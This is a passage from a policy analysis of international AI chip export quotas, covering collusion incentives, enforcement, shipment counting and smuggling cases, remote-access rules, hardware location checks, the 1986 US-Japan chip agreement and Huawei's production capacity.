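The first row gives everyone the same 20% cut, which looks fair but gives the small suppliers a strong reason to cheat. Moving one unit from A to the other two gives A that incentive instead. Even the best division requires more patience than the 0.57 that equal suppliers would need.

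A dominant supplier also limits how strict a voluntary quota can be. If the three members in this example cut sales by equal percentages, all of them would be worse off than without an agreement once their total fell below 30, a 40% cut. Three equal suppliers could cut their sales by two-thirds before that happened. The cut can't be as deep in this example because A already faces little competition and so gains less from ending it. Nvidia, with about 89% of open-market sales, is in a similar position.

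Adding members makes the most profitable sales total harder to sustain. The minimum discount factor required is 0.53 with two equal suppliers, 0.57 with three, 0.61 with four and 0.67 with six. But adding members also reduces the profit each would earn by competing, so the group can cut its total sales further before its members are worse off than without quotas. Six suppliers could cut their total sales by five-sixths, and two by only half.

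### Laboratory markets

*Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001; journal version 2004) reports experiments in which groups of two to five people played suppliers for money, each choosing how much to sell. Pairs colluded to some extent, and groups of three tended to sell about the Cournot quantity. Groups of four or five never colluded and typically sold at least the Cournot quantity.

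Later work largely confirmed this. In *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (2018), Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr combined earlier results and ran two new experiments with 368 participants. They found that collusion fell when the number of suppliers rose from two to three, and again from three to four.

Communication changes the result greatly. In *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018) had 180 people play 24 rounds in groups of two, four or six. The price was 100 minus total sales, and each unit cost 1 to make, so total profit was highest at sales of 49.5. Half the groups could exchange typed messages before each round, but the messages were not binding.

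| Suppliers | Cournot total | Average total without chat | Average total with chat | Rounds of perfect collusion, without and with chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.0 | 57.7 | 49.7 | 23% and 63% |
| 4 | 79.2 | 76.9 | 48.0 | 0% and 67% |
| 6 | 84.8 | 89.6 | 54.1 | 0% and 49% |

From round 20 on, the game had a 5/6 chance of continuing after each round, which works like a discount factor of 0.83. In theory, that is more than high enough to sustain collusion even among six suppliers, yet the larger groups never colluded perfectly without talking. Even when an agreement is possible, the members still have to find one. A formal chip quota would solve this part of the problem, since negotiators would write down each member's share.

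Talking is less effective when suppliers compete on price. *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) reports an experiment in which buyers would pay up to 100 and the supplier with the lowest price won the whole market. Without communication, average selling prices were about 50 with two suppliers, 6 with four and 1 with eight. Communication raised these to 94, 81 and 55. A supplier that undercut the others left them with nothing for that round, which probably made these agreements more fragile.

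Groups can keep benefiting from talking after they have to stop. Fonseca and Normann let six groups of four talk in the first half of the game but not in the second. These groups' average price in the second half was 67, compared with 6 for groups that had not yet talked. But six groups is a small sample, and their results varied widely.

*Communication and Market Sharing* (Freitag, Roux and Thöni, 2020) compared how verified sales figures and communication affect collusion. In the main treatments, groups of three suppliers played in three markets for 20 rounds. Some groups saw verified figures for what each competitor had sold in each market, while others could chat once, halfway through the game. The figures raised prices only slightly, but the single chat led to almost perfect collusion. It helped most when every member explicitly agreed to the plan.

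This counts against Stigler's emphasis on monitoring, but it doesn't show that chip quotas can do without it. Players who got no individual figures still saw combined ones, so they would have noticed a large breach even if they could not tell who was responsible. A chip supplier, however, could hide its extra sales altogether.

The effect of group size may also come mostly from profits, because adding suppliers in a standard experiment makes cheating more rewarding relative to cooperating. Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021), in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, adjusted the payoffs to keep this ratio the same for groups of two, three and four. They reproduced the usual difference between pairs and groups of four with standard payoffs, but with adjusted payoffs the number of suppliers had no effect on average sales or profits.

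A member's incentive to cooperate can be measured by dividing its gain from cooperating by its further gain from cheating. Under standard payoffs, this ratio is 0.89 for two suppliers and 0.64 for four. In the three-supplier example, it is 0.75 for a total quota of 40, 0.25 for 30 and zero for 20. Tightening the quota from 40 to 30 therefore lowers the ratio twice as much as going from two suppliers to four. If incentives matter more than the number of members, chip suppliers should worry less about admitting a fourth member than about how strict the quota is.

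These experiments are a limited guide to chip exports because participants played for small sums (about €15 each in the 2018 experiment with chat) and restricted sales to raise their own profits, not to keep a product from its buyers. Participants' inexperience seems to be a smaller problem. *Communication in Cournot competition* (Waichman, Requate and Siang, 2014) tested both students and managers and found no difference between them when they could communicate freely.

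### When the law does the enforcing

A government that controls all the suppliers can replace their threats with licences and penalties. Each licence states how much a company may export, and exporting more is an offence. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a person who wilfully breaks American export rules faces up to twenty years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The Bureau of Industry and Security can also fine a company up to twice the value of the illegal transaction and take away its right to export.

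Such penalties can work even if suppliers care nothing about future cooperation. With a total of 20 in the three-supplier example, a cheat sells an extra 26.7 units for 1,422 and raises its profit by 711. A fine of twice the value of those sales would be 2,844, so a 25% chance of paying it is enough to make cheating unprofitable. For a total of 15, which profit-seeking suppliers would not agree to, the necessary chance is 27%. The government can also punish the cheat alone, whereas a price war would lead every supplier to sell more chips.

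Actual fines can be much lower than the maximum. Three companies made nearly all the world's hard disk drives when the United States tightened its restrictions on sales to Huawei in August 2020. Two of them stopped supplying Huawei, but the third, Seagate, kept going and sold it about $1.1 billion worth of drives. In 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million, which BIS said was more than twice the profit on those sales. A fine of that size would be enough on its own to deter a company only if the company thought it had roughly an even chance of being fined. The settlement also came more than a year after the sales ended, when Huawei already had the drives.

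One government can't use licences and prison sentences to bind another, because each issues its own licences and decides whom to prosecute. A government that wants its suppliers to exceed their share can license more exports, and the companies then break no domestic law. A treaty can make this a breach of international law, but no police force or licensing office can compel the government to comply. Other members can stop complying too, or retaliate in some other way. Governments therefore face much the same problem as the three suppliers. OPEC's members, for example, have routinely exceeded their quotas.

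Unlike a supplier, a government may care about the harm that exported chips could do, as well as about its suppliers' profits. Suppose each of three governments controls one supplier and thinks that every unit sold, by any of them, does 20 of harm to its own security. The best total for them together is then only 10, and they can sustain it with a discount factor of 0.57, the same as profit-seeking suppliers need for a total of 40. So governments that share a fear could keep to a strict quota without compulsion. If only one government saw any harm, the other two would have the same incentives as profit-seeking suppliers, and the first would have to pay or pressure them to accept so low a total.

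## Counting shipments and finding evasion

Someone has to know how many chips each supplier ships, whether the suppliers enforce a quota themselves or a government does it for them. TSMC, the memory makers, customs offices and data-centre operators each have part of that information, but nobody combines it.

### From wafer to data centre

| Point in the chain | Who has the figures | What they can count | Main source of error |
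|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts | TSMC | Silicon discs entering production for each designer | Share of processors that work |
| Packaging | TSMC and other packaging companies | Processors joined to memory | Units that fail final tests |
| Memory deliveries | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Stacks sold to each customer | Different chips need different numbers of stacks |
| Company sales | Nvidia, AMD and other designers | Chips invoiced, though they publish mostly revenue | Varying prices and misleading billing addresses |
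| Customs | Each country's customs office | Declared value, weight and quantity | Broad categories and repeated border crossings |
| Installed machines | Data-centre operators | Chips in racks and electricity used | Secrecy, and power used for other computing |

A foundry makes processors on wafers, discs of silicon 30 centimetres across. The H100's processor covers 814 square millimetres, so about 63 fit on a wafer. A thousand wafers yield about 38,000 chips if 60% of the processors are good enough to sell, and about 57,000 if 90% are. TSMC and its customers keep the percentage secret, so an outsider who knew exactly how many wafers TSMC had started could still be wrong about the number of chips by a fifth.

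Packaging is a better place to count. Companies test processors before packaging to avoid attaching expensive memory to faulty ones, so most units that enter packaging come out fit for sale. An auditor who knows the mix of products can use memory deliveries to check whether the packaging figures are plausible, since six million stacks are enough for 1 million H200s or 750,000 B200s.

Counting gets harder once the chips leave the factory. In Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2025, Singapore accounted for 18% of revenue by billing address but less than 2% by shipping destination, because customers used Singapore offices to handle their invoices. Customs categories group AI servers with ordinary computers. A chip may go from Taiwan to a server factory in Mexico and then to Texas, so adding up every country's exports would count it twice. The H200s licensed for China should be easier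 to count, since the January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires independent testing in the United States before export.

Data-centre operators know what they have installed, and some governments have begun to ask them. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Power use gives a rough idea of how many chips a site contains. But as Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, it cannot by itself distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and no published study has measured how often monitoring it would raise false alarms. Power monitoring can also miss small projects. Training BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, which would hardly show up in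 the electricity use of a 100-megawatt site.

### A production balance

An auditor with access to a supplier's records could look for undeclared sales with simple bookkeeping. Suppose a supplier has an export quota of 100,000 chips a year and declares that it exported exactly that many:

| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Stock on 1 January | 40,000 |
| Made during the year | +500,000 |
| Declared home sales | −350,000 |
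| Declared exports | −100,000 |
| Expected stock on 31 December | 90,000 |
| Stock the auditor finds | 60,000 |
| Missing | 30,000 |

If the supplier secretly exported the missing chips, it exceeded its quota by 30%. But if the production figure could be 5% too high or too low, the gap could be anywhere from 5,000 to 55,000 chips. With a 10% error, there may be no gap. The error grows with the supplier's total output, while the quota covers only part of that output. Nvidia's models for China made up around 15% of its sales when it could sell them, so a 5% error in its total output would equal a third of its sales to China.

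Delivery delays also cause false alarms. If 20,000 of the missing chips were on their way to customers on 31 December, the next year's deliveries would be 20,000 too high. Adding up several years' figures removes this problem, but a buyer could have been using any illegal chips during those years. Stocks held abroad are also hard to classify. The auditor would have to decide whether the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong were exports, as American law implies, or stock that had not yet reached a user.

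A more serious limit is that the balance only catches suppliers that hide sales. If Nvidia sells a chip to a Malaysian company and declares the sale, its books balance even if that company then sends the chip to China. Most of the known smuggling has worked this way.

### Chips diverted to China

In 2025 Grunewald and Fist estimated for the Center for a New American Security that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers have to infer the scale of smuggling from press reports, advertisements by Chinese sellers and unexplained sales to neighbouring countries.

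The Financial Times made a narrower count in July 2025, using sales contracts, company filings and interviews. It found that at least $1 billion worth of banned Nvidia chips had reached China in about three months. It reported a price of about half a million dollars for a server with eight B200s, and at that price $1 billion would buy roughly 16,000 chips. This is a minimum, since the newspaper could count only the sales it found.

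Epoch AI estimated the total smuggled into China through 2025 at about 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of roughly 300,000 to 1.6 million. This estimate is not directly comparable with the 2024 figure, because it covers several years and counts a B200 as more than two H100s. It still suggests that smuggling supplied a substantial part of China's computing power, and possibly more than the 750,000 H200s Washington later licensed.

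Prosecutors have brought much larger cases since 2025:

| Place and date | What prosecutors described | Position when announced |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, February 2025 | False statements about the final users of servers worth $390 million | Three men charged |
| California, August 2025 | Unlicensed exports of advanced Nvidia chips through a small local company | Two people charged |
| Florida, November 2025 | Exports of 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and attempts to export newer ones | Four people charged |
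| Texas, December 2025 | Exports and attempted exports of at least $160 million of H100s and H200s | One company and its owner had pleaded guilty |
| New York, March 2026 | Sales of $2.5 billion of servers to a Southeast Asian company, at least $510 million of which went to China in a few weeks | Three people linked to the server maker Supermicro charged |

Most of these cases involve a buyer in a permitted country, false papers and resale. If an eight-chip server costs $300,000 to $500,000, the $510 million in the New York case would be about 8,000 to 14,000 chips. If the allegations are true, one scheme moved about as many chips in a few weeks as the lowest estimate for all of 2024. The lowest estimate is therefore probably too low, at least for later years. The cases can't establish the upper end of the range, because they include only the smugglers investigators caught.

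### Rented computing

A shipment quota counts a chip in the country where it is installed, even if its user is elsewhere. If China has a quota of 100,000 chips and Chinese companies rent another 50,000 in Malaysia, they can use 150,000. The United States can get access to rented chips cut off more easily than access to chips inside China, but the customer keeps any model it has already trained on the rented chips.

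Chinese companies rented computing power abroad on a large scale. In ChinaTalk's January 2025 discussion *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said that ByteDance was among the biggest customers of several cloud companies, including Oracle and Google. He also said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

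Renting out computing capacity appeared to be legal. BIS had advised that the provider was not exporting, because it sent the user no goods, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). But BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that exporters needed licences for chips meant for Chinese-headquartered companies outside China, although it did not require legitimate data-centre operators to stop their existing work.

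Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, rented Chinese companies computing power from chips in Southeast Asian data centres, and US officials investigated whether it had also smuggled chips into China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. A count of shipments would have recorded all of Megaspeed's chips as exports to Southeast Asia.

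The authorities were slow to learn of the problem. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Commerce began its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month. The rule on rented computing came seventeen months later, as critics said Commerce had taken too long to restrict exports to the company.

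### The rule of November 2026

The rule's licensing threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s, took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters need a licence when they know that a foreign data centre will give companies headquartered in China or the other listed countries access to more computing power than that. The rule also covers subsidiaries elsewhere whose ultimate parent is in one of those countries.

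The threshold is equivalent to about 330 B200s. It is also about a hundredth of the 75,000 H200s that each of ten Chinese companies could reportedly buy outright, so Washington examines small rentals abroad while licensing much larger sales to China.

The threshold applies to one data centre or to several that share work over a network. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a digital link is enough, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading the chips over several buildings. Law firms describe the total differently. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) refers to access for "companies" from the listed countries, which suggests adding all such customers together, while National Law Review (2026) refers to "a company". If the threshold applies to each customer separately, a data centre could serve ten Chinese companies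 with 700 H100s each without a licence. Under either reading, the threshold does not limit how many chips one company can rent in total from unconnected operators.

The rule relies on exporters to find out who will use the chips. They must obtain records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls those customers. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an exporter is presumed to know of a prohibited use if the data centre's operator refuses to provide enough information. The checks must go beyond the direct customer because, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes, the rule also applies if a customer from an unlisted country is training AI models for a Chinese company.

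These obligations continue after delivery. An operator needs a licence to start renting already installed chips to Chinese companies above the threshold, and operators already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Computing used only to recommend products or content, as online shops and social media do, is exempt but must be reported to BIS.

BIS also claims that some of these rentals were illegal before the rule. In its view, exporters have needed a licence since 2023 for chips in any foreign data centre where a Chinese company used more than half the computing power. Morrison Foerster calls such claims "contestable". They fit poorly with BIS's earlier advice, and BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if it already had that power.

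Separately, the rule requires licences for AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the United States sees a higher risk of diversion. BIS will consider each application individually. Companies headquartered in the United States and their subsidiaries are exempt, but their suppliers must send BIS monthly reports listing the companies involved, the final destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. These reports come closer to a proper shipment count than anything else in the American rules, but they cover only exempt shipments to five countries. In the rule, the United States also threatens import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion.

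The United Arab Emirates is also covered, but it is not one of the five added countries. A&O Shearman correctly trace its licence requirement to a separate rule of July 2026, though Holland & Knight call it new. In July BIS (2026) moved the UAE to a more favoured group of countries, but Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) explains that BIS kept the licence requirement for AI chips. The November rule carries over that requirement, with a presumption that BIS will approve applications.

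UAE government agencies and eight American technology companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, do not need these licences. The Emirati AI company G42 and its subsidiary Core42 are exempt for 270 days, until about April 2027. The threshold for renting to Chinese companies applies in the UAE as it does elsewhere abroad.

The rule also tightens checks at the foundry, where Huawei had used other design firms to hide its orders. Foundries and packaging companies may now need a licence to ship an advanced chip if BIS has not approved its designer and the designer does not qualify as "authorized". Holland & Knight point out that Israeli designers cannot qualify, although Israel signed the San Francisco Declaration the same month.

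### Checks built into the hardware

A chip could help to show where it is. In the simplest design, a trusted server sends it a coded message and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. Since no signal travels faster than light, the greatest possible distance is

distance = speed of light × reply time / 2

Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away. A reply from Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. Network delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not closer. The method fails if someone extracts the key and uses it in another device.

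Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software that uses the security features of its newer chips. The software shows that location checks are technically possible when owners cooperate, but customers choose whether to install it, and a smuggler would have no reason to. Compulsory checks would need a procedure for chips that stop responding, since the cause could be smuggling, a broken network or a machine in storage.

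Other checks work well only with cooperation. Ansari assessed 20 hardware-level mechanisms and rated cloud companies' billing records as ready to use now, but these records don't cover privately owned machines or a customer's use of other providers. Programs that analyze power use and network traffic have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested them against users who try to disguise their work.

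A meter on the chip itself would give better evidence. One proposal is to put 10,000 small security circuits on each processor and let the processor run only while it has a valid usage allowance. At 40,000 transistors each, the circuits would use 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. They would therefore fit on the chip, but Ansari cites an assessment that found no working prototypes. He also cites an estimate that development would take eighteen months to four years, followed by another four years before enough chips had the meter, so a quota starting in 2027 could not rely on it.

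The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips. The SIA (2026), the American semiconductor industry's trade association, opposes it, arguing that the mechanisms are untested, may be infeasible and could damage trust in American chips. In mid-November 2026, a requirement for Commerce to track chips was still only a proposal in the Senate, according to ETV Bharat. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

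The industry's objection is stronger against meters than against location checks, which need less new hardware. Even so, the bill's supporters would have a better case with results from a trial in which testers tried to defeat the checks.

### What an international count would need

Through national licensing, a government learns what its own exporters have applied to ship. To enforce a quota, the members would also have to check one another's figures, which would mean sharing information that is now confidential. American law generally keeps export licence records secret, and TSMC and the memory makers treat their customers' orders as trade secrets. An independent auditor could examine both and report only each supplier's total, so that Nvidia would learn whether AMD had exceeded its quota but not who AMD's customers were.

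The auditor would also need a register listing each chip's serial number and current location. Members would have to agree on when a chip counts as exported or retired, and on how to record a chip that is in one country but rented to a company in another. For rented chips, the register would also have to record the customer and the amount of computing power.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. Suppose the register lists 100,000 chips in a country, and 1,000 of them are missing. If inspectors asked to see 300 chips chosen at random by serial number, the chance of finding at least one missing would be 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If only 100 were missing, the chance would be about 26%. Checking a few hundred chips can therefore detect large-scale diversion, but detecting smaller diversion reliably would require a much bigger sample.

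This works only if inspectors can enter the data centres without giving the operator time to bring in borrowed chips. The United States can make access a condition of a licence, but it needs the host government's cooperation to inspect. It also needs staff, and in 2025 BIS had a single export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. Ansari compares the task with nuclear inspection, in which inspectors rely on seals that show tampering rather than on tamper-proof equipment. For chips, too, it may be enough that an owner cannot move or alter them without leaving evidence, provided all members accept the inspectors' findings.

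## Suppliers outside the agreement

Inspectors can check only the suppliers that have agreed to inspection. A supplier that has not signed can sell as many chips as it likes, and the quota raises the price it can charge. How much this matters depends on how fast suppliers outside the agreement can increase production. In late 2026 the most important of them, Huawei, could not make enough chips even for China.

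### How much outsiders replace

Suppose buyers buy 1 million chips a year, 900,000 from members and 100,000 from outsiders. Suppose also that for each 1% rise in price, buyers buy 1% fewer chips and outsiders make 2% more. If members hold back enough chips to raise the price by 5%, buyers buy 50,000 fewer and outsiders sell 10,000 more. Members' sales therefore fall by 60,000, of which outsiders replace 10,000, so leakage is 17%.

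The general formula follows the same steps. Let s be the members' share of the market, e the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%, and h the percentage by which outsiders raise their output. A 1% price rise lowers total purchases by e% of the market and raises outsiders' sales by (1 − s)h% of it. The members' cut is the sum of these two amounts, so

leakage = (1 − s)h / (e + (1 − s)h)

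With e = 1, the results are:

| Outsiders' response (h) | Leakage if members have 90% of the market | Leakage if members have 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2% | 7% |
| 2 | 17% | 44% |
| 5 | 33% | 67% |

Leakage is higher when buyers are less sensitive to price. If e is 0.5, the price has to rise further before they buy less, and leakage at a 90% share with h = 2 increases from 17% to 29%.

The formula holds for small cuts. It treats all chips as interchangeable, so shares are best measured in computing power. They should also be shares of the market that the quota restricts. Nvidia and AMD's 96% share of open-market sales worldwide would be the wrong figure for a quota on exports to China, where Huawei is strongest.

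The value of h depends mostly on how long outsiders have to respond, because a chip factory takes years to build. While every production line is full and memory is scarce, a higher price earns outsiders more money per chip but barely increases their output, so h is close to zero. Over several years they can spend that money on factories, and h rises. Those factories keep running even if the members later abandon the quota, so a short quota can leave the members with a permanent competitor. Governments can also pay for factories whatever the price of chips, which the formula leaves out.

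### When a small outsider is enough

Members might want to threaten a country with a complete cut-off, for example to make it accept safety rules. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) shows how to model such threats. An article published by the IMF (2026) quantifies its result on alternative suppliers. A medium-sized economy can withstand much of a dominant power's coercion if another supplier has even 10% of the market. If a Chinese alternative grew, a disproportionate part of the loss of American power would occur as the alternative's market share rose from 1% to 10%.

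In a standard model of substitution, losing the members' chips multiplies a buyer's cost of computing by a^(−1/4), where a is the outsiders' share of spending before the cut-off. This assumes that buyers can switch between suppliers fairly easily (an elasticity of substitution of 5). The cost rises to 3.2 times its earlier level if outsiders had 1% of the market, 1.8 times if they had 10%, and 1.3 times if they had 40%. The buyer gains much more when outsiders grow from 1% to 10% of the market than when they grow from 10% to 40%.

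This model assumes that outsiders can serve the whole market at their old price. The IMF article's example is Russia, which developed its domestic payment system after 2014 to prepare for Western sanctions. Adding customers is much cheaper for a payment network than for a chip factory already running at capacity. A chip supplier with 10% of the market and no spare capacity therefore protects buyers much less than the IMF's figure implies, at least until it can build more capacity.

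### The 1986 semiconductor agreement

The closest precedent for an international limit on chip exports was an agreement between the United States and Japan. It covered mainly memory chips and set minimum prices instead of limiting quantities.

Japan's semiconductor exports overtook America's in 1981. In 1985 American companies filed several complaints, accusing Japan of closing its home market and Japanese companies of dumping, which here meant selling chips abroad for less than they cost to make. The complaints covered both DRAM, the working memory of most computers, and EPROM, a type of memory that keeps its data when the power is off.

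The two governments reached an agreement on 2 September 1986, to last until 31 July 1991. GATT's *Trade in Semiconductor Products* (1986) reproduces the text. The United States suspended its dumping cases. Japan promised to encourage its companies to buy foreign chips, and a confidential side letter recorded the American industry's expectation that foreign suppliers would win slightly more than 20% of the Japanese market. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) would collect each exporter's costs and prices and prevent sales to the United States below that company's "fair value", so more efficient companies could charge less.

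The agreement also covered exports to other countries, because American chipmakers competed with Japanese ones there too and buyers would otherwise have moved their orders abroad. Japan promised only to monitor the costs and prices of these exports "as appropriate".

GATT's *Japan* (1988), the report of the panel that later examined the agreement, describes how MITI monitored shipments to sixteen markets, which took nearly all of Japan's chip exports. MITI used Japan's existing CoCom licensing system, so exporters had to report their prices before shipping. In January 1987 it lowered the value at which a shipment needed a licence from 1 million yen to 50,000 yen. Applications almost doubled, and some took months. MITI also published quarterly forecasts of supply and demand and urged manufacturers to match them. It said that it set neither minimum prices nor production quotas, but Japan told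 Washington in April 1987 that it had used "administrative guidance to achieve production cut-backs".

By American calculations, Japanese companies were still selling DRAMs outside Japan and the United States at 59% of fair value at the end of February 1987, and EPROMs at 64%. SUNS (1987) reported that chips were also much cheaper inside Japan than the minimum export prices, so traders could profit by buying them there and selling them abroad. In April the Reagan administration put 100% tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese goods, including computers and televisions. It lifted some of the tariffs later that year as dumping in other countries declined, but kept others because American chip sales in Japan had not grown as expected.

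Other countries felt the effects quickly. Singapore told the panel that deliveries that had taken four to six weeks now took up to three months, and that DRAM prices had risen 50%, from $1.80 to $2.70. Hong Kong said its electronics companies had been forced to switch to other suppliers, often at higher cost. Brazil had trouble finding suppliers outside Japan and the United States. Leakage had begun, but suppliers outside the agreement did not yet have many chips to sell.

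The European Community brought the case to GATT. It complained that high Japanese prices raised costs for European users and helped American exporters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan, U.S. to Discuss GATT Chip Ruling*. Japan replied that companies had limited their exports voluntarily, in their own interest. The panel rejected this in March 1988. It found that companies had strong enough reasons to follow MITI's requests and that the limits depended on government action, which made the requests equivalent to formal export controls. It also ruled against the licence delays, though Japan had changed that procedure in November 1987.

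When GATT members met to adopt the report, Japan's ambassador disputed the finding about the forecasts but promised to comply, according to SUNS (1988). In March 1989 Japan said it would collect prices only after chips had been exported (Raghavan, 1989, *Japan Modifies Microchip Export Monitoring*). MITI could still criticise a cheap sale to a third country, but only after the chips had left.

### What the agreement caused

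The United States gave the panel contract prices in Europe for a common DRAM, the 256K. They fell from $2.50 in August 1986 to $1.75 in early December, then rose from $1.90 in early April 1987 to $2.75 in October. The timing of the increase fits the agreement, since it followed MITI's production cuts and began around the time of the American tariffs. The yen was worth about the same in October as in April, so the exchange rate does not explain the increase.

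Other evidence is less clear. In Japan's own export figures, the yen price of 256K chips sold to Europe was only about 4% higher in August 1987 than in September 1986. Demand for computers was also recovering from a slump, and European dumping investigations gave Japanese companies another reason to raise prices. The panel found "some evidence" of higher export prices but did not think the figures gave a clear picture. Prices rose further in 1988, during a worldwide DRAM shortage. The production cuts probably made that shortage worse, but strong demand would have raised prices anyway.

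South Korean companies were outside the agreement and could sell at any price. Samsung, which became the largest DRAM maker in 1992, would almost certainly have kept investing without the agreement. It had entered the business in 1983 and developed a 256K chip two years before the agreement. The agreement probably helped by raising prices just when Samsung was losing money on memory, which helped it pay for the next generation of factories.

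A Samsung DRAM chip did the same job as a Japanese one, so customers could switch with little effort. AI chips are harder to replace, because developers have to adapt their software to each supplier's chips. This should keep leakage lower at first than it was for memory, but only until developers have adapted their software to the outside suppliers' chips.

### How much Huawei can make

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2026 vary widely. World Journal's *華為逆襲 今年AI晶片出貨將倍增*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, gives about 1.5 million AI chips, twice as many as in 2025. Half of them would be from the new Ascend 950 family. CNAS earlier cited two forecasts, of 300,000 and 700,000 chips. The gap may be partly because some forecasters separately count the two pieces of silicon in each older Ascend 910C.

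Huawei expected to sell about $12 billion of AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. As a rough check, dividing revenue by the higher output figures gives about $10,000 per chip in 2025 and $8,000 in 2026. This fall is odd because Huawei raised its prices in 2026, so either the output figure of 1.5 million chips for that year is too high or the revenue forecast, made in the spring, was too low.

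The chips are also weaker than Nvidia's:

| Chip | On sale | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 2023 | 1,979 | 141 | 4.8 |
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 1,000 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 1,000 | 144 | 4.0 |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 2,000 | 288 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3,600 | 288 | 14.4 |

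The Ascend figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, and those for future chips are Huawei's plans. The article lists the H200 at 4,000 trillion operations per second and concludes that the 960DT will be half as fast. But 4,000 appears to be Nvidia's rating for sparse calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. The 960DT should match the H200's ordinary rating, more than three years after that chip came out, but would be less than half as fast as Nvidia's B200.

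At these speeds, 750,000 Ascend 950s provide as much computing power as about 380,000 H200s. The other 750,000 chips add the equivalent of 290,000 to 570,000 more, depending on whether the count refers to finished 910Cs or the pieces of silicon inside them. Huawei's 2026 output is therefore equivalent to between 670,000 and 950,000 H200s, if the 1.5 million figure is right. Nvidia shipped about three times the higher figure in the last quarter of 2025 alone.

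Production capacity is the main limit on Huawei's chip supply. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, has no EUV machines, so it prints fine patterns by exposing each wafer several times with older equipment. This is slower and produces more faulty chips. Tom's Hardware expected Huawei's planned 750,000 Ascend 950PRs to fall short of demand.

Memory is a further constraint. The United States has restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China since December 2024, and Huawei now designs its own. By September 2026 it had raised the price of its 950DT chip by 60%, blaming tight supplies of components, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*. The AI company DeepSeek alone planned to install at least 160,000 of these chips in Inner Mongolia.

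Chinese chipmakers aim to produce more than 500,000 advanced wafers a month by 2030, up from about 30,000 in 2025, according to World Journal. Output would have to grow by about 75% a year, and much of that growth would depend on foreign lithography machines that the MATCH Act would ban. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, reportedly told investors that limited production capacity would hold back Chinese chips from 2026 to 2028 and that the shortage should ease noticeably in about five years. If he is right, h will stay low for the first few years of a quota and then rise.

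### Other outsiders, and exports so far

Cambricon is the next most important Chinese supplier. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that it planned to make about 500,000 accelerators in 2026, more than three times as many as in 2025. Like Huawei, Cambricon depends on SMIC, so the two compete for the same production lines, and adding their targets together could overstate what China can make. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that the two companies were set to dominate China's AI server market.

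Morgan Stanley expects Chinese suppliers to have a combined 86% of their home market by 2030, up from less than half in 2025, according to Mint's *Huawei’s Plan to Become China’s Nvidia*. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* forecast a slightly higher share. If foreign suppliers had only 14% of the Chinese market, the leakage formula with e = 1 and h = 2 would give 63%. A quota on exports to China that works in 2027 could therefore achieve little by 2030 if Chinese factories had spare capacity by then.

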